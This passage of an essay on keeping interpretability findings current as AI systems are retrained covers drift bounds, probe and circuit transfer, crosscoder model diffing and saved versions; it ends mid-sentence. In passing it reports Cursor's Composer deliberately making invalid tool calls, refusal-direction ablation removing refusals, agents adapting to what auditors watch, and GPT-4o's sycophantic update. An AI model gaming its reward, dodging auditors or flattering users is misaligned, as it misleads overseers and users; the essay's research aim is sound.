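Kuh, Petsche and Rivest (1990), in *Learning Time-varying Concepts*, analysed a small case. Half of a circle is labelled "yes" and the other half "no", and the dividing line turns a little at each step. The learner sees a random point on the circle, guesses its label and then finds out the answer. After each mistake, the learner also finds out exactly where the line is, which makes the task easier. Even so, if an adversary keeps turning the line away from the learner's last guess, and each turn changes the labels of 1%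 of the points, the learner will guess wrong about 8% of the time.

Mistakes in that case grow with the square root of the drift, so the line must turn at a quarter of the speed to halve them. If the line turns in a random direction each time, mistakes grow as the drift to the power of two thirds, and halving them takes just over a third of the speed. The lender might face both kinds of drift. Customers' habits change regardless of what the analysts believe, while a broker's agent may learn what the analysts look for and do something else.

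Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, covered a much wider range of yes-or-no rules. They measured drift as the share of cases on which the rule gives a different answer from one example to the next. The permitted error, ε, is the share of cases the learner may get wrong. The complexity of the possible rules, d, is the largest number of cases that those rules could sort in every possible way. If the lender approved everybody above some income, d would be 1, because no such rule could refuse the richer of two applicants and approve the poorer one. Their result has roughly this form:

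Tolerable drift per example ≈ constant × ε² ÷ d

The square appears because a lower error target requires more examples and also allows less drift while the learner collects them. To get the error down to ε, the learner needs roughly d/ε recent examples. Over that many examples, the rule moves by d/ε times the drift per example. This movement has to stay below about ε, because otherwise the older examples are too outdated to learn from. The drift per example therefore has to stay below about ε divided by d/ε, which is ε²/d.

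If d is 10 and we ignore the constant, a learner who may be wrong 10% of the time needs about 100 examples and can tolerate a rule that changes on 0.1% of cases with each new example. A learner who may be wrong only 5% of the time needs about 200 examples and can tolerate a change on 0.025% of cases. If the allowed error is halved, the rule must change about four times more slowly. For the method that Helmbold and Long analysed, a logarithmic term makes that factor closer to five in this case.

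A cleverer method wouldn't help much. Helmbold and Long proved that for two common families of rules, those that separate cases with a flat boundary and those that put them in a box, no method can tolerate more drift than some constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. In their example, trucks drive slowly along dusty roads, and each truck may or may not be spraying water. Nobody can know whether a truck is spraying until they look at a spot it has already passed, so the first guess about each truck is no better than a coin toss. More trucks on more roads mean more of these guesses, which is why a more complex rule tolerates less drift.

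Under the currency formula, cutting the out-of-date share from 10% to 5% requires change to be only about half as fast, because one visit to a page recovers everything about it. Learning requires a larger slowdown, because a more accurate learner needs more evidence and the rule must also change less while they collect it. The lender's analysts are learning about their system rather than copying it, so the percentages in the table above are probably too optimistic for them.

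Helmbold and Long's main result assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If it may not be, they showed only that a learner can come within ε of the best rule it considers, provided drift stays below a constant times ε³ ÷ d, with a similar logarithmic term. Halving ε would then require change to be about eight times slower. This weaker guarantee would apply to the lender's analysts if the model sorted applicants by something that only partly overlaps with "irregular income".

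These results are more encouraging for the lender in one respect, because the bounds limit drift per example rather than per day. Helmbold and Long point out that the bounds can also guide how often to sample. A program that learns from each of the lender's few thousand daily loans can cope with several hundred times as much drift per day as an analyst who reads ten files. Prediction may therefore be easier to keep up than explanation or intervention, because a long list of past decisions helps much less with those two.

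The results help analysts reason about scale, but they don't set a maximum rate at which the lender can change its model. For a model with millions of weights, d may be so large that the guarantee is useless in practice, although the model might still be easy to predict on ordinary applicants. The bounds have to hold for any kind of applicant and any sequence of small enough changes, including very unlucky ones.

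### When the assumptions fail

The currency formula assumes that changes come at random times. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by visiting about 720,000 pages at 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted the random pattern well. But daily visits were too infrequent to show faster changes in detail, and four months was too short for very slow ones. Pages that somebody updates on a schedule also might not fit the pattern. *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content* (2013) also notes daily and weekly trends in how often pages change.

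Companies often update AI on a timetable, as the lender does with its models. If every part changed every 60 days, and analysts studied it every 120 days without regard to the timetable, each study would stay current for 30 days on average, so currency would be 25%, not 43%. If they studied each part just after an update, the study would stay current for 60 days and currency would be 50%. Currency is usually higher when changes come in bursts than when the same number come at random times, because a study made after a burst stays current through the quiet period that follows.

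The formula also counts every part equally. Suppose six of the lender's 60 parts change every 12 days, the rest change every 60, and the analysts still study each part every 120 days. Only 10% of their knowledge of the six fast parts is current at any time, but the total falls only from 43% to 40%. Weighted by importance, the share of their knowledge that is current is 27% if those six parts account for half of what matters to the lender, and close to 43% if they hardly matter.

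Some studies also reach the wrong conclusion. If three in ten do, the share of parts that the analysts describe correctly drops from 43% to 30%, and the analysts may not know which reports to distrust.

A crawler copies a page almost instantly, but even a successful study takes time. If each study takes 20 days, its report describes the part as it was 20 days earlier, and 28% of parts will have changed by the time their reports are finished. This lowers currency to 31%. Hiring more analysts can't fully make up for the delay, because even the newest report would be 20 days behind. Currency could never exceed 72%, even if the lender had enough analysts to start a new study of every part every day. To reach 90%, the lender would have to finish each study in about six days or slow the rate of change.

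The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that parts are independent. Simultaneous changes do little harm. If a retraining alters 20 parts in one night, currency drops sharply that night, but its long-run average stays the same as long as the changes still come at random times and each part changes as often as before. The error is more serious when a change to one part alters how another behaves. If the findings about a part hold only while that part and two others stay unchanged, they expire three times as fast. Currency stays at 43%, since it counts only whether each part itself has changed, but the share of studies whose findings still hold is 17%. Halving the rate of change for every part would raise that share only to 32%. A record of changes could mislead analysts here, because it would list no change for a part whose own code and weights were the same as before, even if its behavior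 had changed.

Answers to questions about the whole system are the most likely to be out of date. To forecast how removing the bank-statement tool would affect seasonal workers, the lender needed four people's knowledge of four different parts. If each person's knowledge is current 43% of the time, and they studied their parts at unrelated times, all four will be current together only about 3.5% of the time. If they study the four parts together, once every 120 days, the combined answer will be current 12.5% of the time for the same amount of work. They can do this only if they know which parts belong together, and restructuring can change which parts those are.

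In all these figures, any change to a part counts as invalidating the findings about it, but some findings may carry over between versions. If half of the changes left the findings intact, the share of findings that still hold would rise from 43% to 63%, the same as if the lender had halved its rate of change.

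## How much knowledge of one version carries over to the next?

If a share c of findings survives each change, findings expire at a rate of (1 − c)r rather than r, and the currency formula becomes:

Currency = (1 − e^(−(1 − c)rT)) ÷ ((1 − c)rT)

In the lender's example, rT was 2. If 80% of findings survive each change, (1 − c)rT falls to 0.4 and currency rises from 43% to 82%. The analysts would have to study every part five times as often to get the same result through extra work alone. If 20% of findings survive, currency rises to just 50%.

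The lender therefore has good reason to find out its own c. Researchers have begun to measure something close to c in language models, which the lender's agents run on. How much carries over depends heavily on the kind of finding.

### Four kinds of finding

When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to detect some property. For example, the lender's analysts could train a probe on a few hundred labelled bank statements to flag when an agent is reading a forgery. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears when the model deals with a particular thing, such as rent payments or words of doubt.

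A circuit is a set of a model's components that together carry out a task, such as finding the rent in a bank statement. A steering direction is a pattern that researchers add to or remove from a model's activations to change what the model does. For example, adding the "refusal direction" to a chat model makes it refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

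A probe is mostly useful for predicting a model's behavior, a circuit for explaining it, and a steering direction for changing it. If changes to the model make some of these tools fail more often than others, the lender could keep one of the three abilities and lose another.

### Moving probes and steering directions

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether an auditor can keep using an old probe on a new version. He used four base models, which developers train first and then turn into products, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its stronger model R1 by training the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1.

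Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to detect harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the successors. The harmless and harmful test questions both used alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On the base models, the probes scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 88% to 93% of the time. On the eight successors, that figure changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. On a second set of questions, not used to train the probes, it changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points.

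The probes kept working even though the models' internals had changed. In each successor, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. Directions that had nothing to do with safety turned about as far under distillation, and the size of the turn didn't predict how well a probe would work. Activations have thousands of dimensions and a probe responds to movement along only one direction, so much of the change may not affect its output. Discarding every finding whenever the activations shifted would mean losing many findings that still hold.

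Those successors all came from the same base as the original model. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of moving tools between models that different companies had trained separately. They had 110 pairs to test, drawn from 11 chat models of 1 billion to 72 billion weights in five families.

Separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so somebody has to translate a direction before it means anything in the second model. Armstrong and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They passed the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model, and counted how often it refused harmless requests. They then compared this with the effect of the second model's own refusal direction:

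Recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) ÷ (effect of the model's own tool − effect of no tool)

For example, recovery is 50% if a model that normally refuses no harmless requests refuses 80% of them with its own direction and 40% with the carried one. The same test was run with a "correctness direction", which ranks the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives average recovery for refusal and for two question sets, ARC (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

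| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A negative figure means the model did worse with the carried-over tool than with no tool. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the successes didn't come merely from disturbing the model. For refusal, only 16 extra harmful prompts and 16 extra harmless ones raised recovery from 54% to 102%.

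The map works where its prompts cover the part of the model's activity that the tool uses. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, without needing any labels from the second model. They prove that if the two models correspond linearly in the region concerned, the expected angle θ between the carried tool and the model's own has a limit:

sin θ ≤ κ × √(1 − coverage²)

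Here κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. With κ at 1, coverage of 0.99 keeps the angle below about 8°, while coverage of 0.8 allows up to 37°. In the experiments, refusal directions lost their effect more sharply as coverage fell than those angles might suggest. They recovered 99% of their effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8.

It's easy to fit a map on the wrong prompts. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and these prompts included no candidate answers. If the lender's analysts fitted a map only on genuine bank statements, their forgery probe might fail on the new version for the same reason.

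The refusal result is less useful in practice than it looks, because anyone with those 32 prompts can build a new refusal direction in the second model and get 97% of the full effect. Carrying a tool over saves more work when building it requires labelled examples. The carried ARC direction was worth about 25 labelled questions. Armstrong and colleagues also moved the question-answering and sentiment tools between base models and chat models, which is closer to the lender's situation. With suitable prompts, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

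### When a tool outlives its explanation

A probe can keep working even when nobody knows why it works. Tsatsos also tested his probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. They wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, so they were evidently responding partly to the appearance of harm. The probes ranked requests about as well on the distilled models as on the base models. But an analyst who took a high score to mean that the model had recognised a harmful request would have been wrong about many requests on the base models and probably about more on the distilled ones.

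Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, similarly found that models contain some information about whether their answers are right but hardly use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then tested it on other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that such probes rely on changed at most 5.5% of the models' answers.

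Armstrong and colleagues got far better transfer with their correctness directions, but they used them only to rank answers, not to steer the model. The two results are compatible if a tool can extract accurate information from a model that the model itself doesn't use. There is stronger evidence that the refusal direction is part of an explanation, since adding it changes what the model does.

Usama and Chang also compared the activations of 14 models on 800 problems, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. Average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models took in problems in much the same way but produced answers differently. If this also held between versions, analysts might keep most of what they knew about how the lender's agents read a bank statement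 but lose much of what they knew about how the agents reach a decision, which is what a refused applicant asks about.

That may be too pessimistic, because these models came from different families, and successive versions of one model should have more in common. But the high score for the early layers may overstate how much the models learned in common. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 when compared with each other, against 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity probably comes from the models' shared design.

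Sometimes the method for producing a finding still works on the next version, but the finding itself no longer holds. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes method-level transfer, where a general procedure works on several models, from mechanism-level transfer, where the same internal signature predicts the outcome in all of them. A method that still works shortens T, because analysts can produce new findings faster, but it doesn't raise c, because the old findings have still expired.

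### Circuits

Circuits are closer to explanations than probes are, but the evidence that they carry over is weaker. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a larger model's circuits from a smaller model's. They scored how much each component of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion weights mattered for a task, and learned a table that converts those scores into scores for the components of a 3-billion-weight model. In the strictest test, they learned the table on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

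Each circuit's score was the share of the model's normal performance it restored when the other components received misleading input, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The carried-over circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.25 for a random translation and 0.38 for circuits found by analysing the larger model directly. It is surprising that they beat the circuits found directly, and the most likely reason is that direct analysis is still rough. Results were worse between models further apart in size, and much worse for another family, Qwen-2.5. The method also carries over only a ranking of which components matter, so someone would still have to work out what those components do.

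A circuit may not even carry over from one question to the next within a single, unchanging model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of four simple tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant in three models. They then checked, for 136 pairs of variants, whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. A circuit that restored 93% of performance when the question was about the first object in the list restored only 27% when it was about the eighth.

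A circuit can also perform well without describing a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the box task, the standard method returned one circuit that did well on both, although the circuit for arithmetic alone was useless for boxes. The lender's analysts might find a circuit that seems to explain how an agent locates rent payments but combines two methods, one for short statements and one for long ones. If retraining changed only the method for long statements, the circuit would still pass a test on short ones.

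Comparisons between versions need a baseline. If analysts find a circuit using one set of statements and test it on the next version using another, a failure could come from the new statements rather than the change in version. They should first check whether the circuit works on the second set in the old version.

### Studying only what changed

If most of a model stays the same between versions, analysts can save time by studying the differences, an approach called model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to the version control software that lets programmers review the changed lines of a program without rereading the rest. They report that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to the model recognising that it is being tested emerged during training.

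A program has lines to compare, but a retraining may change millions of weights slightly, and a list of those changes would tell an analyst almost nothing. A crosscoder turns them into something people can read by learning one shared dictionary of features for both versions. Researchers run the two versions on the same text and record their activations at one layer. An encoder converts both sets of activations into a single list of active features. Two decoders, one for each version, then try to rebuild that version's activations from the list. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders until they rebuild the activations well with only a few active features at a time. Researchers can then compare how strongly the two decoders use each feature:

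New version's share = strength in new decoder ÷ (strength in new decoder + strength in old decoder)

A share near 1 suggests that the feature exists only in the new version, a share near 0 that it exists only in the old one, and a share near 0.5 that both have it.

These shares can be badly misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 3,176 features that an early type of crosscoder had marked as new in the chat version of Gemma 2, a small Google model. Most weren't new. Some had been faintly present in the base model, but the crosscoder's training method penalised weak features and pushed their strength there to zero. In other cases, the base model already represented the same concept through a different combination of features.

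Minder and colleagues largely solved this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features marked as new then really were new, including one that activates when a user says something false. The crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the versions. Using it to convert the base model's activations into the chat model's closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole responses.

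Crosscoders also tend to miss differences between models, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models is more likely to enter the dictionary than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a synthetic test where the real differences were known, this method found more of them but usually raised more false alarms. They then compared Llama and Qwen models and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-Chinese narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad feature for pro-Chinese narratives. They argue that in a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. That seems right for a single audit, but the lender's analysts already can't finish their work on time, and every false alarm would take time from another part of it.

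Comparison gets harder when a new version has a different design. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its components for each piece of text. The features did not divide clearly into those shared by both models and those exclusive to one. Some features counted as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models, so a shared feature does not necessarily do the same job in both.

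A standard crosscoder also can't show that a new version uses an old feature more or less often, because it produces a single list of active features for both versions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) got around this by feeding the crosscoder two copies of the same version's activations, to read each version separately. The paper applied this method to a small "student" model before and after training on a "teacher" model's word-by-word scores of its answers. With each of three teachers, no feature appeared or disappeared, and more than 98% of the frequently used features changed in frequency by less than 20%.

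This is the most encouraging result for carry-over, since a dictionary of the old student's features would still fit the new one. But the few larger changes were in important features. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, became active 35% less often, while one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. In another experiment, preparatory training followed by the same kind of teaching raised a student's average score on three maths tests from 9.7% to 22.0%, and the preparatory training added no features. A model can evidently improve a lot by using its existing features differently. Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid a penalty, and if it already had the features it needed to ask them, a list of new features might not have shown that change either.

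### From transfer scores to a carry-over rate

A recovery of 54% means that one tool kept 54% of its effect, not that 54% of findings survived. To estimate c, someone has to list findings, decide what counts as survival and count how many survive. If survival means at least 80% recovery, Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction survived in 97% of 500 runs when the map included 16 prompts of each kind. It would fail most of the time with a map fitted on maths problems.

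Which findings researchers test probably affects the result even more. They have mostly tested familiar properties such as refusal and sentiment, and Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their recovery averages any models in which the original kind of tool didn't work. Something rarer, such as a habit of favouring one broker's applicants, might carry over much less well. These transfer studies also used only open models with at most 72 billion weights, so it's unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

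A single value of c can be misleading because some kinds of finding may carry over much better than others. Suppose 95% of the lender's probes survive each change but only 40% of its circuits do. On the lender's usual schedule, 95% of its knowledge from probes would be current, but only 58% of its knowledge from circuits would be. Its analysts would be much better at predicting what the system does than at explaining it.

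The formula also assumes that every finding has the same chance of failing at each change. If the same 80% of findings survived every change and the other 20% always failed at the first one, currency would be 89% rather than 82%, and the analysts could concentrate on the 20% that fail.

Small updates should leave more findings intact than large ones. Tsatsos looked at some models trained only by reinforcement learning, the method Cursor uses for Composer, and found their activations almost identical to those of their base models. But small updates are also more frequent. Even if 99% of findings about Composer survived each update, only 71% would survive a week of updates every five hours.

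All of these studies compare models, but the lender restructures its system far more often than it retrains its models. The evidence on restructuring is indirect but not reassuring, because some findings did not hold when only the input changed. Tsatsos set his probes' alarm threshold to catch 90% of harmful requests in one set of questions. In another set, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34%. New instructions or a new document format could change what the lender's agents read just as much, so a probe might stop working even if the weights stayed the same.

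The lender could measure carry-over for its own system by keeping 50 findings, each with a test, and rerunning the tests after every change to the weights or the rest of the system. If 40 passed, it would estimate c at 80%, although with so few findings the true figure could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The analysts could also use the ten failures to decide where to look next. Such tests are much easier to write for predictions than for explanations, and a probe that passes may still be responding to something other than what it is meant to detect.

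## Can saved versions be studied while the live system runs on?

If the lender had saved a complete copy of its system on the first day of the analysts' ten-week pass, all 60 reports could have described the same version instead of several, while the lender kept retraining its models and making loans. This is the main case for versioning. People can copy software exactly, unlike a bank branch or a power station, and the copy stays the same when the original changes.

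Analysts can also alter a saved copy in ways that would be unsafe on the live system. For example, they can remove the bank-statement tool, rerun last month's applications and count how many seasonal workers the agents would now refuse. No applicant loses a loan because of the experiment, and several analysts can experiment at once, each on their own copy. So versioning probably helps most with the intervention test, which is hard to run safely on a system in use.

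Analysts can use a series of saved versions to find out when a behaviour began. Cursor's coding model Composer can go through about 100 versions in three weeks, and at some point it learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. If Cursor had kept every version, its staff could test the middle one, rule out half of the updates and repeat. Seven tests would be enough to find the update responsible, but only if the habit appeared once and then stayed. If Cursor had kept only every tenth version, about four tests would narrow the search to a stretch of ten updates, and more tests would not narrow it further.

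### What a saved version has to contain

Published weights are the final product of a complex development process and aren't enough by themselves for many kinds of research, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's first release set a good standard for documenting training. According to *OLMo* (2024), it included the final weights, more than 500 intermediate copies, the training code, the full training text, tools for working out which text the model had read at each step, and all the measurements logged during training.

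The lender would have to save more than that, because its agents also depend on everything around the weights.

| What to save | At the lender | What analysts lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The repayment and pricing models, and the agents' language model | They can't run the version at all |
| Instructions, tools and code | The agents' orders, the bank-statement reader, all settings | The models run, but the agents behave differently |
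| Memory | Notes the agents keep on brokers and past applicants | The agents treat a familiar broker as a stranger |
| Records of inputs | Applications, statements, messages from brokers' agents | They can't rerun a past decision |
| Logs | What each agent did, in what order, and in which version | They can't tell whether a rerun matches the original |
| Training data and code | Repayment records and the order in which the model saw them | They can see what a model does but not what in its training led to it |

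The lender doesn't control all of this. If it rents the agents' language model over the internet, only the supplier can save the weights. If a tool queries an outside credit bureau, the lender can keep the bureau's past answers but can't send new queries to the bureau as it was in March. The records of inputs include real people's bank statements, which the lender may have to delete.

The lender can check whether a copy is complete by running past applications through it. If the copy reaches the logged decision in only 940 of 1,000 applications, either something is missing or the agents' choices are partly random. It's much better to run this check in the week the copy is saved, when somebody can still find the missing piece.

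### A freezer full of bacteria

Biologists have studied saved versions of a changing system for decades. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day his team moves 1% of every population into fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, or roughly every 75 days, they freeze a sample. The samples stay viable more or less indefinitely (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*), so the team can thaw an ancestor and examine it beside its descendants while the live populations go on evolving. Lenski told the NSF, the US science funding agency, that they can also make bacteria from different generations compete.

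The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, just before generation 31,500, a few bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to use it, very weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, their descendants used it so well that the population grew several-fold.

The change might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations that seemed harmless might have made the trait easier to evolve. The frozen samples could be used to test these explanations. If only the rare mutation mattered, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to evolve the trait again. If earlier mutations mattered, only bacteria that already had them should do so at a noticeable rate.

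In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) regrew bacteria from 12 points in the population's history and tested about 40 trillion cells, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. None of the 8.4 trillion cells descended directly from the ancestor evolved the ability to use citrate, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Of the 270 clones they tried, 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had mattered, though the trait was very rare even in the later bacteria.

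Four years later, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) identified the genetic change in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. They sequenced 29 clones from different generations and found that every citrate user, and none of the others, carried at least one extra copy of a short stretch of DNA. The duplication placed a gene for importing citrate, normally inactive when oxygen is present, under the control of a genetic switch that works in those conditions.

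To test this, they put the new arrangement into a thawed bacterium from generation 32,000 that couldn't use citrate. It could then use citrate, but only barely. Adding many more copies enabled it to use citrate well. When they gave the same many-copy DNA to the 1988 ancestor, it grew poorly on citrate, which again suggested that earlier mutations had contributed.

The lender's analysts would like to do this. If refusals of seasonal workers jumped in version 31, they could go back to version 20, repeat the later retrainings without one month's repayment records, and see whether the jump still happened. Their replay could be more exact than the biologists' because they could give the model the same records in the same order.

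Saved versions can also help answer questions that nobody had thought of when they were saved. In the citrate population, bacteria that used citrate lived alongside bacteria that didn't for more than 10,000 generations before the second group died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski could test a possible cause of the extinction because the team had routinely frozen samples (*Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, 2015).

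The work was slow, however. The trait appeared around 2003, the replay results were published in 2008, and the genetic mechanism was published in 2012. In 2018, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues still described the earlier events that had helped the trait evolve as incompletely known, in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. By then the live population had gone through more than 30,000 generations since the trait appeared.

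### Models with a published history

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Pythia, a family of small language models published in 2023, became a standard subject for research on training because it came with 154 checkpoints per model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Pythia is now more useful as history than as a guide to current models. Ai2's later models are much stronger, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight base model outperformed other fully open models and came within a few points of strong rivals on maths and code.

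Even a large set of checkpoints may miss the important moment. *Learning to Read Out* studies how models learn to turn their internal activity into words, and much of what it investigates happens around step 1,000. Olmo 3 was unsuitable because its main training stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. TinyLlama's first checkpoint comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. Similarly, a lender that saved one version a quarter could miss a fault that came and went within a month. It makes sense to save most frequently when the system is changing fastest, but people often don't know when that was until later.

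Researchers also tend to study far fewer versions than are available. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) uses 30 of the 267 checkpoints that Ai2 published for one small model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for each of the others. The researchers may not have needed more. Still, saving a version takes minutes and studying it can take weeks, so a company that relies on versioning may accumulate many versions that nobody has studied.

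Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, argues that interpretability has concentrated too much on finished models. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most researchers study how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. She thinks the answer often lies in training. Some structures that look important may be vestigial, meaning they developed early in training and no longer matter. In models that classify images, for example, single neurons often respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, performance improved, though someone looking only at the finished model might conclude that it needs them.

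Timing can also support an explanation. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra and her colleagues found that in one kind of language model, a certain structure formed and the model then quickly got better at some difficult grammar. Something else could have caused both, so the timing isn't proof, but an analyst with only the last version could not have seen it.

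She would also like researchers to compare several training runs of the same model, because small accidents early in training can change a model permanently. The twelve bacterial populations allowed the same kind of comparison. All twelve became much fitter on glucose, so that outcome was predictable, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. Pythia similarly includes nine extra runs of each model from different random starting points. The lender could retrain its repayment model ten times from one set of saved data. If only one of the ten refused more people after midnight, the pattern would probably be an accident of that run, and the analysts could stop looking for its cause in the data.

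A checkpoint from the middle of training is a poor substitute for a finished model, however. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models from complete training runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and mathematical reasoning. This hardly affects the lender, because each of its saved versions would be a finished model that had made real decisions. It does affect researchers who use checkpoints as stand-ins for smaller products, and they often have little choice. Saphra says that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals.

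### When nobody outside has the old version

The dispute over Facebook's news feed shows the problems that missing versions can cause. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on experiments with its users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched a random group of Facebook users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December, and compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual algorithm. Their 2023 paper in *Science* reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed. It concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation.

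The usual algorithm changed during those three months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. Many were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the vote. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and continued after the experiment ended.

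If the changes reduced the untrustworthy share by 24% for the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32% without them, instead of 41%. This estimate is rough, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, and a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes.

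According to Slashdot's press report *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it did during the study, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The press report also quotes the journal's view that no correction was warranted, though *Science* published a correction to the paper by Guess (2024) that December.

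Even if Meta was as open as it says, readers of the paper could not have known that the algorithm it described had changed partway through the study. A dated list of changes would have warned them. With saved copies of the algorithm and a sample of the posts available to each user, researchers could also have run October's version on November's posts. That would have shown which posts users would have seen, but not how they would have reacted.

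### Putting an old version back

Companies also keep old versions so that they can return to them. OpenAI returned to one in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too flattering. Staff can roll back a system without understanding the fault, as long as they know that the older version didn't have it. This makes rollback fast, but it also makes it tempting not to investigate the fault. If a company deletes the faulty version, it loses its best chance of finding out what went wrong.

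Restoring a saved version is most reliable when nothing else has changed since it was saved. Lenski's team froze all twelve of its bacterial populations in 2020 because of the pandemic and restarted them from the frozen stocks that September. The restart carried little risk because the bacteria went back into the same medium at the same temperature.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried to return to an earlier version of its software under very different conditions. The SEC, a US financial regulator, describes the attempt in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

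In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the marker in incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to install the new code on one server, and nobody checked the installation.

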